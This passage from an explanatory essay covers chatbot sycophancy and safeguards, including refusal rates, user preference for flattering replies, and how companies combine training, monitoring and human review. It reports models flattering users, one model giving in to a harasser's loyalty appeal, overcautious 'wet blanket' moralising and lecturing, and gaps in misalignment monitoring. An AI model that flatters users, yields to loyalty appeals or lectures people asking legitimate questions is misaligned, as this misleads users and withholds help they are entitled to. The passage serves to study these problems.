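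Reducing sycophancy can also make a model colder. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A model need not be colder to be less sycophantic, since the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be blunt were about as accurate as the originals, and the sample reply about the aircraft contradicts the user gently. But a model that has learned to doubt people's plans may doubt harmless ones too.

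Refusals are a smaller problem than they once were. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 refused none of the sensitive but legitimate requests when it had no system prompt, and 0.34 per cent of them in claude.ai. But these tests count refusals, and a chatbot can answer a question and still lecture the person who asked it. Rules that protect the man with the mission also affect many people who are well. Someone whose tablets make him groggy, for example, may want to know about side effects, and would reasonably resent a reply that treats him as a psychiatric emergency.

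Users may also dislike a less flattering chatbot. People who lost GPT-4o petitioned for its return, and Cheng and colleagues found that participants preferred sycophantic replies. In ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with OpenAI's safety summaries and replies written without them, which is unsurprising because the summaries affect very few conversations. A general reduction in flattery changes everyone's chatbot, so it is harder to get users to accept.

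### Combining the safeguards

Google DeepMind advises combining remedies in mixed cases, which for the harasser would mean reviewing his account and retraining the model that gave in to him. OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations follows this advice fairly closely. The company trains the model, gives it notes about earlier danger signs, and sends cases of planned violence to human reviewers. Anthropic also combines training with system prompts and monitoring.

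The coverage is uneven, though. OpenAI calls alignment its main way of preventing misaligned behaviour in GPT-6 Astra and monitoring an extra layer. The misalignment monitoring it added at the model's release covers conversations in which the model uses tools, but none of the three men's chatbots needed a tool. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) list the same three areas of dangerous capability as the 2025 Preparedness Framework.

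Companies also still test for the two causes mostly separately. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card puts harmful requests under model safety, mental health under health and deception under alignment, and no heading in those chapters mentions sycophancy. Both companies break down their scores for harmful requests by subject, such as self-harm or threats, not by whether the user appealed for loyalty. They could test the effect of such appeals before release with little extra work. They would resend the harmful requests they already use with a line like the harasser's added, then compare the refusal rates.
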